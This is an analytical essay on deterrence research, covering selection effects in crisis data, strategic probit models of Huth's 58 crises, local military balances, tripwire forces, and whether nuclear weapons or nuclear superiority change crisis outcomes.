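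Fearon also argues that a challenger should find out what it can get by pressure and negotiation before it turns to war. By the time it is drawing up war plans, it has probably concluded that the other side won't concede enough, and one more threat is unlikely to change that. Researchers who look for documentary proof of an intention to attack will tend to find it in crises that have reached this stage.

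Lebow and Stein drew a different lesson from the low success rate. They argued that leaders under strong pressure to act become prone to psychological biases and either ignore counterthreats or react violently to them. Fearon replied that rational challengers would produce the same low rate. He is right, so the rate can't be used to decide between the two theories.

The low success rate could also have a simpler explanation. Crises without an attack can lack archival proof that a threat worked, and discarding them would lower the rate even if challengers chose their targets at random. One way to tell the explanations apart would be to check which crises Lebow and Stein discarded. The discarded successes should mostly involve defenders that looked doubtful beforehand if selection explains the gap, and crises with poor archives if missing proof does. Fearon doesn't make this comparison and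 turns to individual cases instead.

### July 1914 and Venezuela

In the crisis of July 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary faced three possible opponents and had a different expectation of each. They were almost certain that Serbia would fight and thought that Russia might. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that a war confined to Serbia and a war with Russia and France were about equally likely, according to the assistant's diary. He considered British intervention possible but less likely.

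If challengers select themselves as Fearon says, Serbia's resistance should have been the most believable threat and the least effective. Serbia mobilized almost at once, as expected, but this did not prevent the attack. Russia's military preparations soon persuaded the Germans that Russia would fight, but the Germans had already accepted that risk. British warnings were easier to doubt, and German leaders still hoped for British neutrality on the day Britain declared war. Yet one British warning did seem to have an effect. On 29 July the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, warned that Britain could not stand aside for long if France became involved, and Bethmann then cabled Vienna twice to urge restraint. Fearon thinks that an earlier and firmer British warning might have worked.

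But all three attempts at deterrence failed, so the claim that the British one had the best chance is counterfactual. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has also argued that news of Russia's partial mobilization did more than Grey's warning to make Bethmann change course. Fearon disagrees, but he calls his results "supportive rather than decisive" and points out that the Germans had reason to think Russia's choice depended partly on Britain's.

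Fearon contrasts 1914 with the Venezuelan crisis of 1902–03. Germany asked in advance how the United States would react to the use of force to collect debts. In November 1902 Secretary of State Hay replied that Washington would regret it but would not oppose it as long as nobody took territory. Germany went ahead, expecting little trouble. President Theodore Roosevelt then concentrated the fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration. Historians still argue about whether Roosevelt made a serious threat at all, so the crisis is a good example of a doubtful threat that worked. But Germany had far less at stake in Venezuelan debts than it did in 1914. Fearon would say that this supports his argument, since Germany took a large risk only when it cared a great deal. Two cases can't show whether the difference came from the expected risk or simply from the smaller stake.

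### When selection disappears

The argument holds only if challengers estimate the defender's resolve reasonably and act on that estimate. In the worked example, suppose they can't tell firm defenders from doubtful ones and put the chance of resistance at 60 percent for both. Then c must be below 0.67, and 20 opportunists join the ten determined states against each type of defender. A counterthreat from either type stops 20 of the 30 challengers, or 67 percent. The reversal disappears because the challengers ignored the evidence that would have produced it.

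Fearon considers this kind of misperception as an explanation for his result on trade. Trade seemed to predict which defenders would fight, yet counterthreats did not fail more often where trade was high, which could mean that challengers had overlooked it. Such a mistake would not surprise him, but he doubts that measures this crude could detect it, since governments know far more about a defender than its trade figures. His caution is sensible, because no evidence could count against the theory if every unexpected result could be explained as misperception.

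Challengers also have to lose something by backing down. If c were zero for everyone, all 90 opportunists would challenge even a defender that was 90 percent likely to resist, and counterthreats would work 90 percent of the time against everybody. This could happen in practice. Fearon observes that people at home sometimes applaud a small state's leader for standing up to a larger state, even if the leader then retreats. He adds that Saddam Hussein's statements before the Gulf War were hard to read because nobody knew whether he would suffer for bluffing.

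Finally, there have to be some determined challengers. Without the ten states that attack whatever happens, counterthreats in the example would always succeed.

### Why crises alone can't settle it

A finding that counterthreats fail unusually often when the defender and protégé have an alliance would fit Fearon's argument. But the same pattern could appear even if alliances deterred nobody, because governments may sign treaties mainly with protégés that already have dangerous enemies.

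In the example, the firm defender faced about 13 challengers, ten of them determined, because its reputation had deterred 87 other states. In the alternative world, there were only ever 13 potential challengers, ten of them determined, and all 13 made a challenge. A list of crises would look the same in both worlds because it would leave out the 87 states that considered a challenge and decided against it.

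Researchers sometimes try to avoid the problem by limiting their conclusions to the crises in their sample. Signorino (2002), in *Strategy and Selection in International Relations*, explains why this doesn't help. Restricting a sample by an observed factor can be harmless, so a study of European crises may still be right about European crises. But when hidden motives affect both who enters the sample and what happens next, the estimates are wrong even for the cases in the sample. In the worked example, ten percent of all potential challengers are determined, whichever defender they face. Among those who challenge the firm defender, 75 percent are determined, compared with 12.5 percent of those who challenge the doubtful one. A regression without a measure of determination will include its effect in the estimated effect of the defender's credibility.

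Fearon sees general and immediate deterrence as two decisions in one process, so he prefers not to think of this as a bias to correct. He thinks a study of crises misleads only if someone uses it to draw conclusions about deterrence as a whole. But deterrence as a whole is what matters to a government deciding whether to sign an alliance.

### Studying the start and the outcome together

The obvious remedy is to include cases in which no challenge occurred. A joint model has one equation for whether a challenge occurs and another for how it ends, and it allows the unexplained parts of the two to be related. If states that challenge unexpectedly also tend to attack unexpectedly, this may reflect hidden motivation, and the model can adjust its other estimates to account for it. The method comes from the economist James Heckman's work in the 1970s. According to Miller's *You Don't Need to Analyze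 International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets*, it spread among researchers on international conflict in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

The study closest to Fearon's question is Sprecher's (1999) dissertation, *Signaling Commitments by Investing Costs*. Sprecher examined twenty alliances from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries in which a major power joined one or more minor powers to deter an adversary. He modeled general deterrence and crisis escalation together and concluded that alliances deter better than earlier research had assumed. Whether an alliance prevented a challenge depended largely on how much time and money the defender had invested in it. Once a crisis began, the major power was more likely to intervene if the challenge threatened important benefits it got from the alliance, even if it was weaker than the challenger.

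This fits Fearon's claim that studies that look only at crises underrate alliances, because they miss the challenges that alliances prevent. But every protégé in Sprecher's study had an alliance, so he could compare larger commitments with smaller ones but couldn't show how the protégés would have fared without a treaty. Defenders may also spend more on the alliances they value most, so their spending may partly reflect a commitment that challengers could see in other ways.

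In *Conflict Emergence and Escalation in Interactive International Dyads*, Kinsella and Russett looked at an earlier stage of conflict, asking whether the conditions that affect first expressions of hostility between two states are similar to those that affect militarized disputes. Using data on pairs of states from 1951 to 1992, they compared a model that accounts for selection with one that lets causes work in combination. They report that both come close to theoretical models of conflict. Their data cover a much wider range of behavior than the 58 crises, but a militarized dispute need not involve a defender or a counterthreat, so the study is only indirect evidence about deterrence.

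In *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, Danilovic instead designed her hypotheses to account for challengers' beliefs before a crisis, which nobody can observe. She found that powerful states are less likely to give in, and she reads this as support for the expected effects of selection. The support is weak because most theories would also expect powerful states to hold out.

Joint models can also misrepresent the first decision, whether to make a challenge. The usual version adds up the factors that make a challenge more or less likely, but the challenger's decision rule contains a weighted average that doesn't reduce to a simple sum. Signorino tested how much this matters with simulated data, in which he knew the right answer. The simulated states anticipated each other's choices and had related hidden motives. Ignoring the anticipation caused larger errors than ignoring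 the relation between motives. The usual joint model did better only when states were almost completely uncertain about each other's preferences.

By that standard, Signorino and Tarar's model of the 58 crises gets the more important part right, because it includes the challenger's calculation about the defender. But it leaves out the decision to start the crisis. Signorino and Tarar suspect that this omission explains one of their odder results, that an alliance between defender and protégé appears to make war more attractive to the challenger. They would have preferred to estimate the whole sequence, but it has many more outcomes, so they would have needed far more cases, including some in which nothing happened. To include those, researchers would first have to decide which states count as potential challengers in a year when none of them made a threat.

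## Does the local military balance decide the outcome?

Stronger defenders succeed more often in the 58 crises. The conventional view and Fearon's both predict this, but for different reasons. On the conventional view, challengers back down because they see that they can't win quickly, which would mean a defender should get troops to the scene. On Fearon's view, strong defenders mostly face half-hearted challengers, so their success would be weak evidence of how extra troops would affect a determined one.

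### Three ratios

Huth's immediate balance counts only ground troops who are in forward positions and can join the battle at once. His short-term balance counts standing ground and air forces plus the first class of trained reserves, which is roughly what each side could send to reinforce the front.

Signorino and Tarar explain that Huth's measure of the long-term balance is more complicated. For each state, Huth multiplied its share of the world's military personnel and spending by the sum of its shares of steel production, industrial fuel consumption, urban population and total population. He then divided the result for the defender and protégé by the challenger's. A defender with twice the challenger's military share and twice its resources therefore scores 4 rather than 2.

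The other two measures leave out warships, which is a problem because many of the defenders are sea powers like Britain and the United States. And because the measures are ratios, an ordinary logit treats an improvement from 1 to 2 the same as one from 4 to 5, although the first turns parity into a clear advantage and the second adds to a force that was already overwhelming.

A more serious problem is that Huth measured the immediate balance late in the crisis, so it includes whatever the defender sent in response to the challenge, such as the British troops who landed in Kuwait on 1 July. It therefore reflects the defender's resolve as well as its strength. Challengers can observe the other two balances before they make a threat.

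### The case for quick victories

Huth expected the first two balances to matter more than the third. According to Fearon, he took the argument from the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who distinguished three ways to attack. A challenger can pursue limited aims, such as a strip of territory, try to defeat the defender in one rapid offensive (a blitzkrieg), or fight a war of attrition and try to outlast the other side. Armies prefer to be on the offensive and badly want to avoid attrition, so a challenger will mostly consider whether a limited attack or a blitzkrieg would work. That depends on the troops at the front and those that can reach it soon. Steel production matters only in a long war, and a challenger has little wish to start a war it expects to be long.

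The 1988 results matched this expectation. Threats were significantly more likely to work when the immediate and short-term balances favored the defender, but the long-term balance had no statistically significant effect. Huth concluded that a defender deters by being able to deny the challenger a quick and decisive victory.

In one of Fearon's equations, which uses the variables Huth preferred, a one-unit increase in the immediate ratio multiplies the odds of success by about 3, and a one-unit increase in the short-term ratio multiplies them by about 5. This doesn't mean reserves are more useful than front-line troops, because to raise the short-term ratio by one unit, the defender's side would have to add forces equal to the challenger's whole standing army, air force and first reserves.

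The result for the immediate balance also depends on which other variables are in the equation. The coefficient of 1.28 quoted earlier was about twice its standard error. When Fearon controls for whether a minor power was challenging a major one, the coefficient is 0.86, with a standard error of 0.48. When he also includes measures of the defender's interest in the protégé, it is 0.61, with a standard error of 0.76, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 24 crises after 1945, the correlation between the immediate balance and success is only 0.08. So there is some evidence that local forces matter, but it is weaker than the 1988 result suggests.

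### Major powers against minor ones

Fearon lists the 19 crises in which the short-term balance favored the defender by more than the average. Threats worked in 16 of them, compared with 18 of the other 39. This is weaker evidence for Huth than it first appears, because most of the 19 have a major power defending against a minor one, such as Britain against Greece in 1886 or the Soviet Union against Turkey in 1957.

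So Fearon sorted all 58 crises by the status of the two sides. When a minor power challenged and a major power defended, the defender's threat worked in 18 of 20 cases, or 90 percent. In the other 38 it worked 16 times, or 42 percent. (The article gives the second group as 34 cases and 47 percent, but this must be a slip. Twenty and 34 don't add up to 58, and the chi-square statistic that Fearon reports, 12.4, requires 38 cases. With 34 it would be about 10.)

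Fearon's lists also make it possible to check whether the short-term balance adds anything once the status of the two sides is known.

| Successful threats | Short-term balance above average | Not above average |
|---|---|---|
| Minor challenger, major defender | 14 of 15 | 4 of 5 |
| All other crises | 2 of 4 | 14 of 34 |

Status makes a large difference in both columns, while the balance makes a small difference in both rows, though two of the groups have only four or five cases. Fearon's regression also suggests that status matters more, since only minor-major status remains significant when the military balance measures are included.

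On the conventional account, a minor power that threatens a major power's protégé and then retreats has discovered during the crisis that its opponent is stronger. Fearon finds it hard to believe that 18 governments misjudged their opponents in this way. Iraq, for example, already knew that Britain had the better army before British troops landed. He adds that if minor powers were so bad at judging strength, some of them should also have tried to resist major powers and then given in. But a major power challenged a minor one in only one of the 58 crises (Italy against Turkey in 1911), and even there Italy's status as a major power is debatable.

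His own explanation is that the minor powers knew who was stronger but doubted that the stronger state would bother to fight. The Soviet Union had only recently become close to Syria when Turkey threatened it in 1957. Libya threatened Chad in 1983 after French troops had withdrawn and France had declined to resist an earlier Libyan advance. In such cases a counterthreat gives the challenger new information about the stronger state's willingness to fight, and the challenger retreats.

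Strength still matters in this account. War with a major power is so unattractive to a minor one that even a moderate chance of it deters the minor power. In the challenger's rule from the Kuwait example, U(war) is very low, so a counterthreat only has to raise p a little. But Fearon rejects the idea that the challenger changes its mind about the balance of forces.

There are reasons to be careful with the 18 out of 20. Fearon noticed the pattern while looking through the cases, so his estimate that it would arise by chance less than once in a thousand samples somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence. Two of the 20 cases list "Serbia/Russia" as the challenger, and Russia was a major power, but moving both to the other group changes the rates only to 89 and 45 percent. Fearon also suggests a second reason for the pattern, that leaders of minor powers may suffer less at home for backing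 down and so have less to lose from a probe.

We can learn little about rivals of similar strength from the lopsided cases. Fearon lists all 24 crises after 1945, and by his definition of a major power, eight had major powers on both sides. Threats worked in six of those eight. The United States deterred the Soviet Union over Iran, Turkey and West Berlin. It also deterred China over Taiwan and later over the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. China deterred the United States over North Vietnam. China's threat on behalf of North Korea failed in 1950, as did the Soviet Union's on behalf of Vietnam in 1979.

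Six out of eight is a good record, but in five of the six successes the defender had nuclear weapons, so its conventional forces may have mattered less. Threats did worse before 1945, when they worked in nine of 23 crises, excluding those in which a minor power challenged a major one. The 23 include disputes between minor powers, so they don't give a success rate for major powers alone.

### Solving the crisis backward

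The same troops influence both sides' decisions, but an ordinary logit models only one of those decisions. Signorino and Tarar therefore derived their statistical equations from a game-theoretic model of both sides' choices, a method called strategic probit.

They first split the value of each outcome into a part that everyone can observe and a private part. The private part is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. They set its variance to 1 because they can't estimate the scale of the values separately from the amount of uncertainty.

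Then they solve the game from the end, which gives the challenger's estimate of p, the chance that the defender will fight:

p = Φ[(Ud(war) − Ud(capitulation)) / √2]

Φ is the probit curve, and d marks the defender's values. The √2 appears because the comparison involves two private draws, whose variances add.

The challenger then applies the rule from the Kuwait example. The researcher, who can't see the challenger's private values, gets only a probability of attack, a:

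a = Φ[(p × Uc(war) + (1 − p) × Uc(capitulation) − Uc(status quo)) / √(p² + (1 − p)² + 1)]

The top line is that rule, with c for the challenger. The bottom line again adds up the variances of the private parts. The probabilities of the three outcomes follow directly:

- deterrence succeeds: 1 − a
- the defender gives way: a × (1 − p)
- war: a × p

Finally, Signorino and Tarar make the observable values depend on the measured factors in the data, so that the immediate balance, for example, affects both sides' value for war. They then estimate the coefficients as they would for an ordinary probit.

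For a weak defender with little at stake, the estimated observable value of war is about −3.05, with the value of capitulation fixed at zero. Dividing by √2 gives −2.16, which corresponds on the probit curve to a 2 percent chance that the defender will fight.

The immediate and short-term balances have the effects Huth expected. As either one shifts toward the defender, the challenger values war less and the defender values it more. The long-term balance has the opposite effect on the challenger, which values war more when the defender's side has more industry and population, holding existing forces constant. Signorino and Tarar suggest that a challenger may prefer to fight before a rival with great untapped potential can use it. Many German officials thought this way about Russia before 1914. The result could also be a selection effect, as could the similar result for alliances.

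### When more troops mean more war

To show how the model behaves, Signorino and Tarar calculated the outcomes for three imaginary crises. In all three, the defender has no nuclear weapons and no alliance with the protégé.

| | Minimal | Low | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three military balances | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Protégé's reliance on the defender's arms (1–10) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Defender's reliance on trade with the protégé (0–10) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
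| Probability that deterrence succeeds | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Probability that the defender gives way | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability of war | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.24 |

In the minimal case, the defender has so little hope of winning that it almost always gives way, and the challenger, knowing this, attacks. In the low case, the defender is strong enough to fight but too weak to deter, so the challenger attacks and war nearly always follows. The challenger usually holds back only in the moderate case. Signorino and Tarar conclude that arming a weak defender can make war more likely until the defender becomes strong enough to deter.

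These scenarios don't isolate the military balance, though, because arms and trade rise along with it. If only the three balances change and arms and trade stay at their minimal values, the published coefficients give a 33 percent chance of war with the low balances, instead of 96 percent. With the moderate balances, the challenger attacks about 99 times in 100. Deterrence in the original moderate case therefore depends on the arms that make the protégé harder to fight and the trade that keeps the defender willing to fight for it. The trade score of 6 in that case is also far from moderate, since the average in the data is 1.74.

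The conclusion still holds when only the local forces change. In the minimal case, with everything except the immediate balance held constant, the same coefficients give a probability of war of 2 percent when the defender's side has half as many troops as the challenger, 41 percent at parity, about 95 percent when it has one and a half times as many, and below 1 percent when it has twice as many. A defender that reinforced the front from parity but stopped at 1.5 to one would therefore make war more likely.

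In the moderate scenario, slightly more than parity at the front is enough to deter an attack. Troops that haven't reached the front deter less. In the minimal scenario, the defender's side needs either an immediate balance of nearly two to one or a short-term balance of more than three to one to deter an attack.

These thresholds are rough estimates, because the model fits 21 coefficients to 58 cases, fewer than three cases for each. Signorino and Tarar also dropped insignificant variables, which makes the remaining ones look more certain than they are. Even so, some estimates are imprecise. The immediate balance has a coefficient of 5.49 in the defender's value for war, with a standard error of 2.92, so its 95 percent confidence interval just includes zero. The probabilities in the table have no margins of error, and values like 0 and 0.96 are much more definite than 58 crises can justify.

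The rise and fall in the risk of war as the defender adds troops is more certain than the exact numbers, because it follows largely from the structure of the game. If extra troops make the defender willing to fight before they make the challenger unwilling to attack, some range of troop levels will lead to war. Finding where that range begins and ends requires the data, which are least reliable for that purpose.

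### Manchukuo, 1937 and 1938

Two clashes on the same border, a year apart, illustrate the effect of the immediate balance. In both, the Soviet Union was the challenger, Japan was the defender, and the protégé was Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan had set up in northeast China.

In June 1937 Soviet forces captured islands in a branch of the Amur River, which marked the border. Japan demanded that they leave and sent divisions of its elite Kwantung Army, enough to match the Soviet troops in the area. The Soviet forces left. In July 1938 they occupied Changkufeng, a hill on the disputed border between the Soviet Union, Korea and Manchukuo. This time Japan committed about 10,000 troops against 20,000 Soviet troops. The Soviet Union refused to back down, and the two sides fought.

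According to Signorino and Tarar, the two crises have almost the same values on every variable except the balance of forces. The immediate balance fell from 1 to 0.5, while the short-term balance fell only from 0.43 to 0.36. They estimated their model without these two cases and then applied it to them. It predicted almost certain success in 1937 and a 0.97 probability of war in 1938. It also implied that Japan would probably have succeeded in 1938 if it had again matched the Soviet troops on the spot. Without more men there, Japan would have needed a three-to-two advantage in total forces, which was far out of reach.

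The two crises are good support for Huth's emphasis on local forces, because in 1937 the Soviet Union withdrew even though it could mobilize more than twice as many troops as Japan. They are a less demanding test of Signorino and Tarar's statistical model, because Signorino and Tarar chose its variables using data that included both crises.

Signorino and Tarar call the pair a kind of "natural experiment". That would require the number of Japanese troops to have changed for reasons unrelated to anything else that affected the outcome. But Japan sent fewer men in 1938 because it was by then bogged down in a war with China, and it seems to have wanted to keep the clash from growing into a second war. The Soviet government could see this too. Martin Blumenson, a historian they cite, speculates that the Soviets timed the move for when Japan was tied down, and argues that they would have backed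 down if Japan had committed more.

If Blumenson is right, another 10,000 Japanese troops would have made the hill harder to hold. They would also have shown that Japan was willing to risk a wider war, which the Soviet Union had reason to doubt. Fearon emphasizes this second effect, but comparing the two years can't separate it from the first.

### Troops stationed in advance

Huth's measure of the immediate balance combines troops already in place before the crisis with troops who arrived during it. A defender deciding where to put its bases needs to know the effect of the troops already in place alone.

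*Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017), a working paper, examined this with annual data on American deployments to allies since the Second World War. It studied general deterrence, which fails when anyone challenges the ally. Deterrence failed less often when a larger proportion of American military capabilities was on the ally's own territory, and more often when a larger proportion was nearby but somewhere else, as when Marines move from Okinawa to Guam.

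The second result is surprising because nearby forces can come to an ally's aid. Gartzke and Kagotani think the problem is that these forces could go to any of several allies, so a challenger has to guess which ones the United States would defend. An ally may count on the troops for protection while the challenger takes their absence from the ally's soil as a sign of doubt, and such disagreements make probes more likely. Troops stationed on an ally's soil are harder to misread. There are seldom enough of them to defend the ally, so on this view they deter by showing how high the ally ranks among the defender's priorities.

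But governments don't choose where to put bases at random. An ally with many American troops next door is probably in a dangerous region, and it might face more challenges for that reason alone. If the United States also sends troops to an ally's own territory when the danger is greatest there, the true effect of those troops may be larger than the measured one.

At the extreme, the local force is too small to defend anything and serves only as a *tripwire*, meant to ensure that an attack on the protégé kills some of the defender's soldiers. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote during the Cold War that such troops could "die heroically, dramatically", and in a way that guaranteed the matter would not end there. He and others had nuclear war in mind. In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, Slack (2018) asks whether tripwires also work without the threat of nuclear war. He studies immediate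 deterrence, where the challenge is already under way.

Slack argues that tripwire forces deter attacks under two conditions. The first is nationalism in the defender's population, which makes it very hard for the government not to respond when its soldiers are killed. The second is the ability to send a larger force afterward. Without that, the challenger will keep what it took, however angry the public may be. He gives Cyprus as an example of a tripwire that failed because the defender couldn't escalate.

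Signorino and Tarar's model helps explain why the second condition matters. A tripwire of a few hundred soldiers barely changes the ratio of forces, but it may greatly increase p. If the challenger expects to win easily, it attacks anyway, and the tripwire leads to a war instead of a capitulation. Reinforcements make the war itself less attractive to the challenger.

Slack disagrees with Gartzke and Kagotani about how small deployments work. Slack thinks they make it hard for the defender to back down. If so, 500 soldiers may do nearly as much as 5,000, provided that reinforcements can follow. Gartzke and Kagotani think that deployments mainly reveal the defender's priorities through what it spends on them. In that case, the size of the ally's share matters, and a challenger could infer from a token force that the ally is a low priority.

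The available evidence can't settle this. Gartzke and Kagotani's results are about whether challenges occur, and Slack's cases are about what happens after one, so both could be right. Slack chose his three conflicts, Chad, Cyprus and Taiwan, to help him develop a theory. All three also supplied crises to the set of 58, so they are hardly independent of the earlier findings. Chad is the most useful because French forces came and went several times between 1978 and 1987, which lets Slack compare periods within a single conflict. But France may have left because it was losing interest in Chad, and Libya could have noticed that with or without a tripwire.

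Slack also limits his claim to conventional war. A determined challenger that can't invade may make gains through proxies, pressure or small-scale violence that avoids the defender's soldiers. Under Huth and Russett's rules, such a crisis could still count as a deterrence success.

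## Do nuclear weapons make crisis threats work?

Huth also recorded whether each defender had nuclear weapons. In 1988 he expected this to make no difference, because he doubted that anyone would believe a threat to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear state to protect a third state. He found no effect he could reliably distinguish from zero. In 1990 he revised his equation to let the effect of one factor depend on another, and found that nuclear weapons made counterthreats significantly more likely to work. He suggested that psychological biases lead leaders to believe nuclear threats more than they rationally should.

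The 1988 result is too imprecise to show that nuclear weapons don't matter. Fearon reports Huth's preferred equation with the nuclear variable included, and that variable's coefficient is 1.36. This would multiply the defender's odds of success by about 3.9, enough to turn an even chance into 80 percent. But the standard error is 1.00, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 3.3. The estimate is therefore consistent with nuclear weapons cutting the defender's odds nearly in half or multiplying them by almost 28.

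Huth dropped the variable because it missed the 5 percent significance threshold. If nuclear weapons had no effect, an estimate this far from zero would still occur by chance slightly less than one time in five. The estimate is imprecise because only 15 of the 58 defenders had nuclear weapons, and nobody had them before 1945.

### Twelve successes in fifteen

Fearon therefore looked separately at the 24 crises after 1945. Counterthreats worked in 12 of the 15 crises with a nuclear-armed defender and in 2 of the other 9. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred samples.

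Fearon doubts that fear of nuclear war explains this, because a nuclear threat could have persuaded the challenger to back off in at most two of the crises, Berlin in 1948 and Quemoy and Matsu in 1954–55. He thinks challengers avoided issues that clearly mattered to nuclear powers and probed where they expected little resistance. Only one of the 15 nuclear-armed defenders shared a border with its protégé, compared with five of the nine defenders without nuclear weapons. He reads the historical work as showing that the challenger expected resistance in only one or two of the nuclear cases, but in at least six of the non-nuclear ones.

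These two explanations overlap. A nuclear power doesn't have to mention its weapons for other states to fear them, and this fear may be why challengers avoid threatening its most important interests. In that case, the weapons have most of their effect before a crisis begins, so a defender that brandished them during one might gain very little.

Fearon's lists also suggest a third explanation, that the nuclear variable mostly shows which defenders were major powers. After 1945, every nuclear-armed defender was a major power by his definition, and every defender without nuclear weapons was a minor power except China, which appears twice. Major powers didn't need nuclear weapons to deter minor challengers. They succeeded in all 11 such crises before 1945 and in 7 of 9 afterward. If nuclear weapons improved the record, they did so against major-power challengers, against whom nuclear-armed defenders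 succeeded in 5 of 6 crises.

### Berlin, 1948

One of those five successes was the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the land and water routes to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having attacked.

American troops couldn't have held the city. Soviet forces outnumbered the defenders ten to one locally and about three to one in forces that could be mobilized. But only the United States had nuclear weapons. Signorino and Tarar cite two scholars who doubt that this decided the outcome. Richard Betts considers the American nuclear threats vague and their effect unclear. John Lewis Gaddis points out that the B-29 bombers sent to Europe weren't equipped to carry nuclear weapons, although they were the same type that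 had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Signorino and Tarar reach a much firmer conclusion. They estimated their strategic probit model without the Berlin case, then applied it to Berlin. The model predicted that deterrence would almost certainly succeed. When they changed only the nuclear variable, so that the United States had no nuclear weapons, the model predicted that it would almost certainly surrender Berlin. To deter the Soviet Union without nuclear weapons, the United States would have needed slightly more than parity in forces on the spot, or a lead of just over three to two in total standing forces.

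The prediction changes so sharply because nuclear weapons have a large estimated effect on both sides' value for war. They subtract 9.18 from the challenger's value and add 6.65 to the defender's. Dividing the defender's 6.65 by √2, as the model requires, gives a shift of 4.7 on the probit curve, which would turn a 1 percent chance of fighting into a 99 percent chance.

Nuclear weapons don't always prevent war in this model, however. The table shows their effect in the three imaginary crises from the previous section.

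| Scenario | Success without nuclear weapons | Success with them | War without nuclear weapons | War with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Low | 0 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Moderate | 0.76 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

In the minimal case, nuclear weapons make a weak defender willing to fight but do not deter the challenger, so the result is war instead of capitulation. Conventional forces at Berlin were even more lopsided than in that case, so some of the other factors coded for Berlin must have contributed to the model's prediction that deterrence would succeed. The model also predicts that deterrence would have failed, with or without nuclear weapons, if American mobilizable forces had been much weaker than they were.

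I would not put much weight on the near-certainties. The coefficient for the challenger has a standard error of 5.29, so its margin of error includes zero. The coefficient for the defender is more precise, but researchers can't directly observe whether a nuclear-armed defender will fight unless deterrence fails, which happened three times. Britain fought Indonesia and the United States fought North Vietnam, but the Soviet Union left Vietnam to face China alone.

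The counterfactual also removes the bomb and leaves everything else in 1948 unchanged. American conventional forces were weak and the defense budget was low. Without nuclear weapons, the United States might have kept a larger army in Europe or never tried to stay in Berlin. Gaddis himself thinks Washington might not have attempted the airlift.

### How many of the challengers had nuclear weapons?

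The Soviet Union didn't test a nuclear weapon until 1949, so the 1948 Berlin crisis isn't evidence of what happens when both sides have nuclear weapons. The same is true of most of the other cases on Fearon's list.

| Challenger | Protégé and year | Successful counterthreats |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, before its first test in 1949 | Iran 1946, Turkey 1946, West Berlin 1948 | 3 of 3 |
| China, before its first test in 1964 | Taiwan 1950, Quemoy and Matsu 1954–55 | 2 of 2 |
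| India, before its first test in 1974 | Kashmir 1971 | 1 of 1 |
| Turkey, Iraq, North Vietnam, Indonesia, Guatemala, Libya | Syria 1957, Kuwait 1961, Laos 1961, South Vietnam 1964–65, Malaysia 1964–65, Belize 1975 and 1977, Chad 1983 | 6 of 8 |
| China, with nuclear weapons | Vietnam 1979 | 0 of 1 |

Threats succeeded in 12 of 15 cases, but all 12 successes were among the 14 cases in which the challenger had no nuclear weapons. In the other case, China attacked Vietnam in 1979 despite a counterthreat from the Soviet Union, which had a far larger arsenal but did not fight. This record can't show whether nuclear powers are hard to deter, because only one case involved a nuclear-armed challenger.

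Two of Fearon's codings are also questionable. He codes China as a non-nuclear defender in 1964–65, when it deterred the United States over North Vietnam, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964. He also codes Israel as a non-nuclear defender in 1970. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but *Survivability not Superiority* (Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev 2013) cites CIA reports that it developed them in 1967.

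Both crises were successes, the only two among defenders that Fearon classes as non-nuclear. Moving them to the nuclear group would give nuclear-armed defenders 14 successes in 17 crises and leave the others with none in 7. The correlation would be stronger, and there would be two crises between nuclear powers instead of one, with one success and one failure. That success is hard to credit to China's bomb, which was only months old. American leaders had a better reason for caution, since China had sent its army into Korea in 1950.

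### Does the larger arsenal win?

Researchers have had to collect other data to study crises between nuclear powers. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, asked whether the state with the larger arsenal tends to win these crises. He started from the theory of brinkmanship. In that theory, neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war, but each can let the risk of one rise until the other gives in, so the side willing to run the greater risk wins.

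Suppose a state values winning a crisis at 1, conceding at 0 and nuclear war at −100. Holding out is worthwhile as long as the risk of nuclear war is below about 1 percent. If a larger arsenal would limit the state's losses so that it values nuclear war at −80, it can accept a risk of about 1.2 percent. If it instead cares twice as much about winning, it can accept about 2 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why scholars have argued over whether superiority or resolve decides such crises. In this theory, superiority helps only by making nuclear war less terrible for the state that has it.

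Kroenig tested the theory on 26 pairs of nuclear-armed opponents in crises between 1946 and 2001. He controlled for conventional strength, the stakes, and whether a state could retaliate after a nuclear attack, and found that states with nuclear superiority were significantly more likely to win. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his 2018 book, puts the difference at more than ten to one.

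*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reported that nuclear weapons give little leverage. Among more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001, those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states, even after adjustments for possible selection effects. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing what a state wants, and that using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the state that did it. They left open the possibility that nuclear weapons help with deterrence.

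These findings conflict less directly than the debate makes it seem. Kroenig compared nuclear states with larger and smaller arsenals, while Sechser and Fuhrmann compared nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. Kroenig also counted a crisis as a victory if a state achieved its goals, which could include defending what it already had, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at whether demands succeeded. A larger arsenal could therefore help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything from others.

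### Twenty-six pairs counted twice

Differences in the question can't explain the whole dispute, because Kroenig's result is fragile even on his own data. Higgins and colleagues, whose draft is mainly a replication of it, first noted that each pair of opponents appears in the data twice, once from each side. If one side won, the other didn't, so the 52 rows contain much less information than 52 separate crises would. Kroenig tried to allow for this by grouping the rows, but a coding error produced 17 groups instead of 26. Correcting the groups made the standard error about 43 percent larger.

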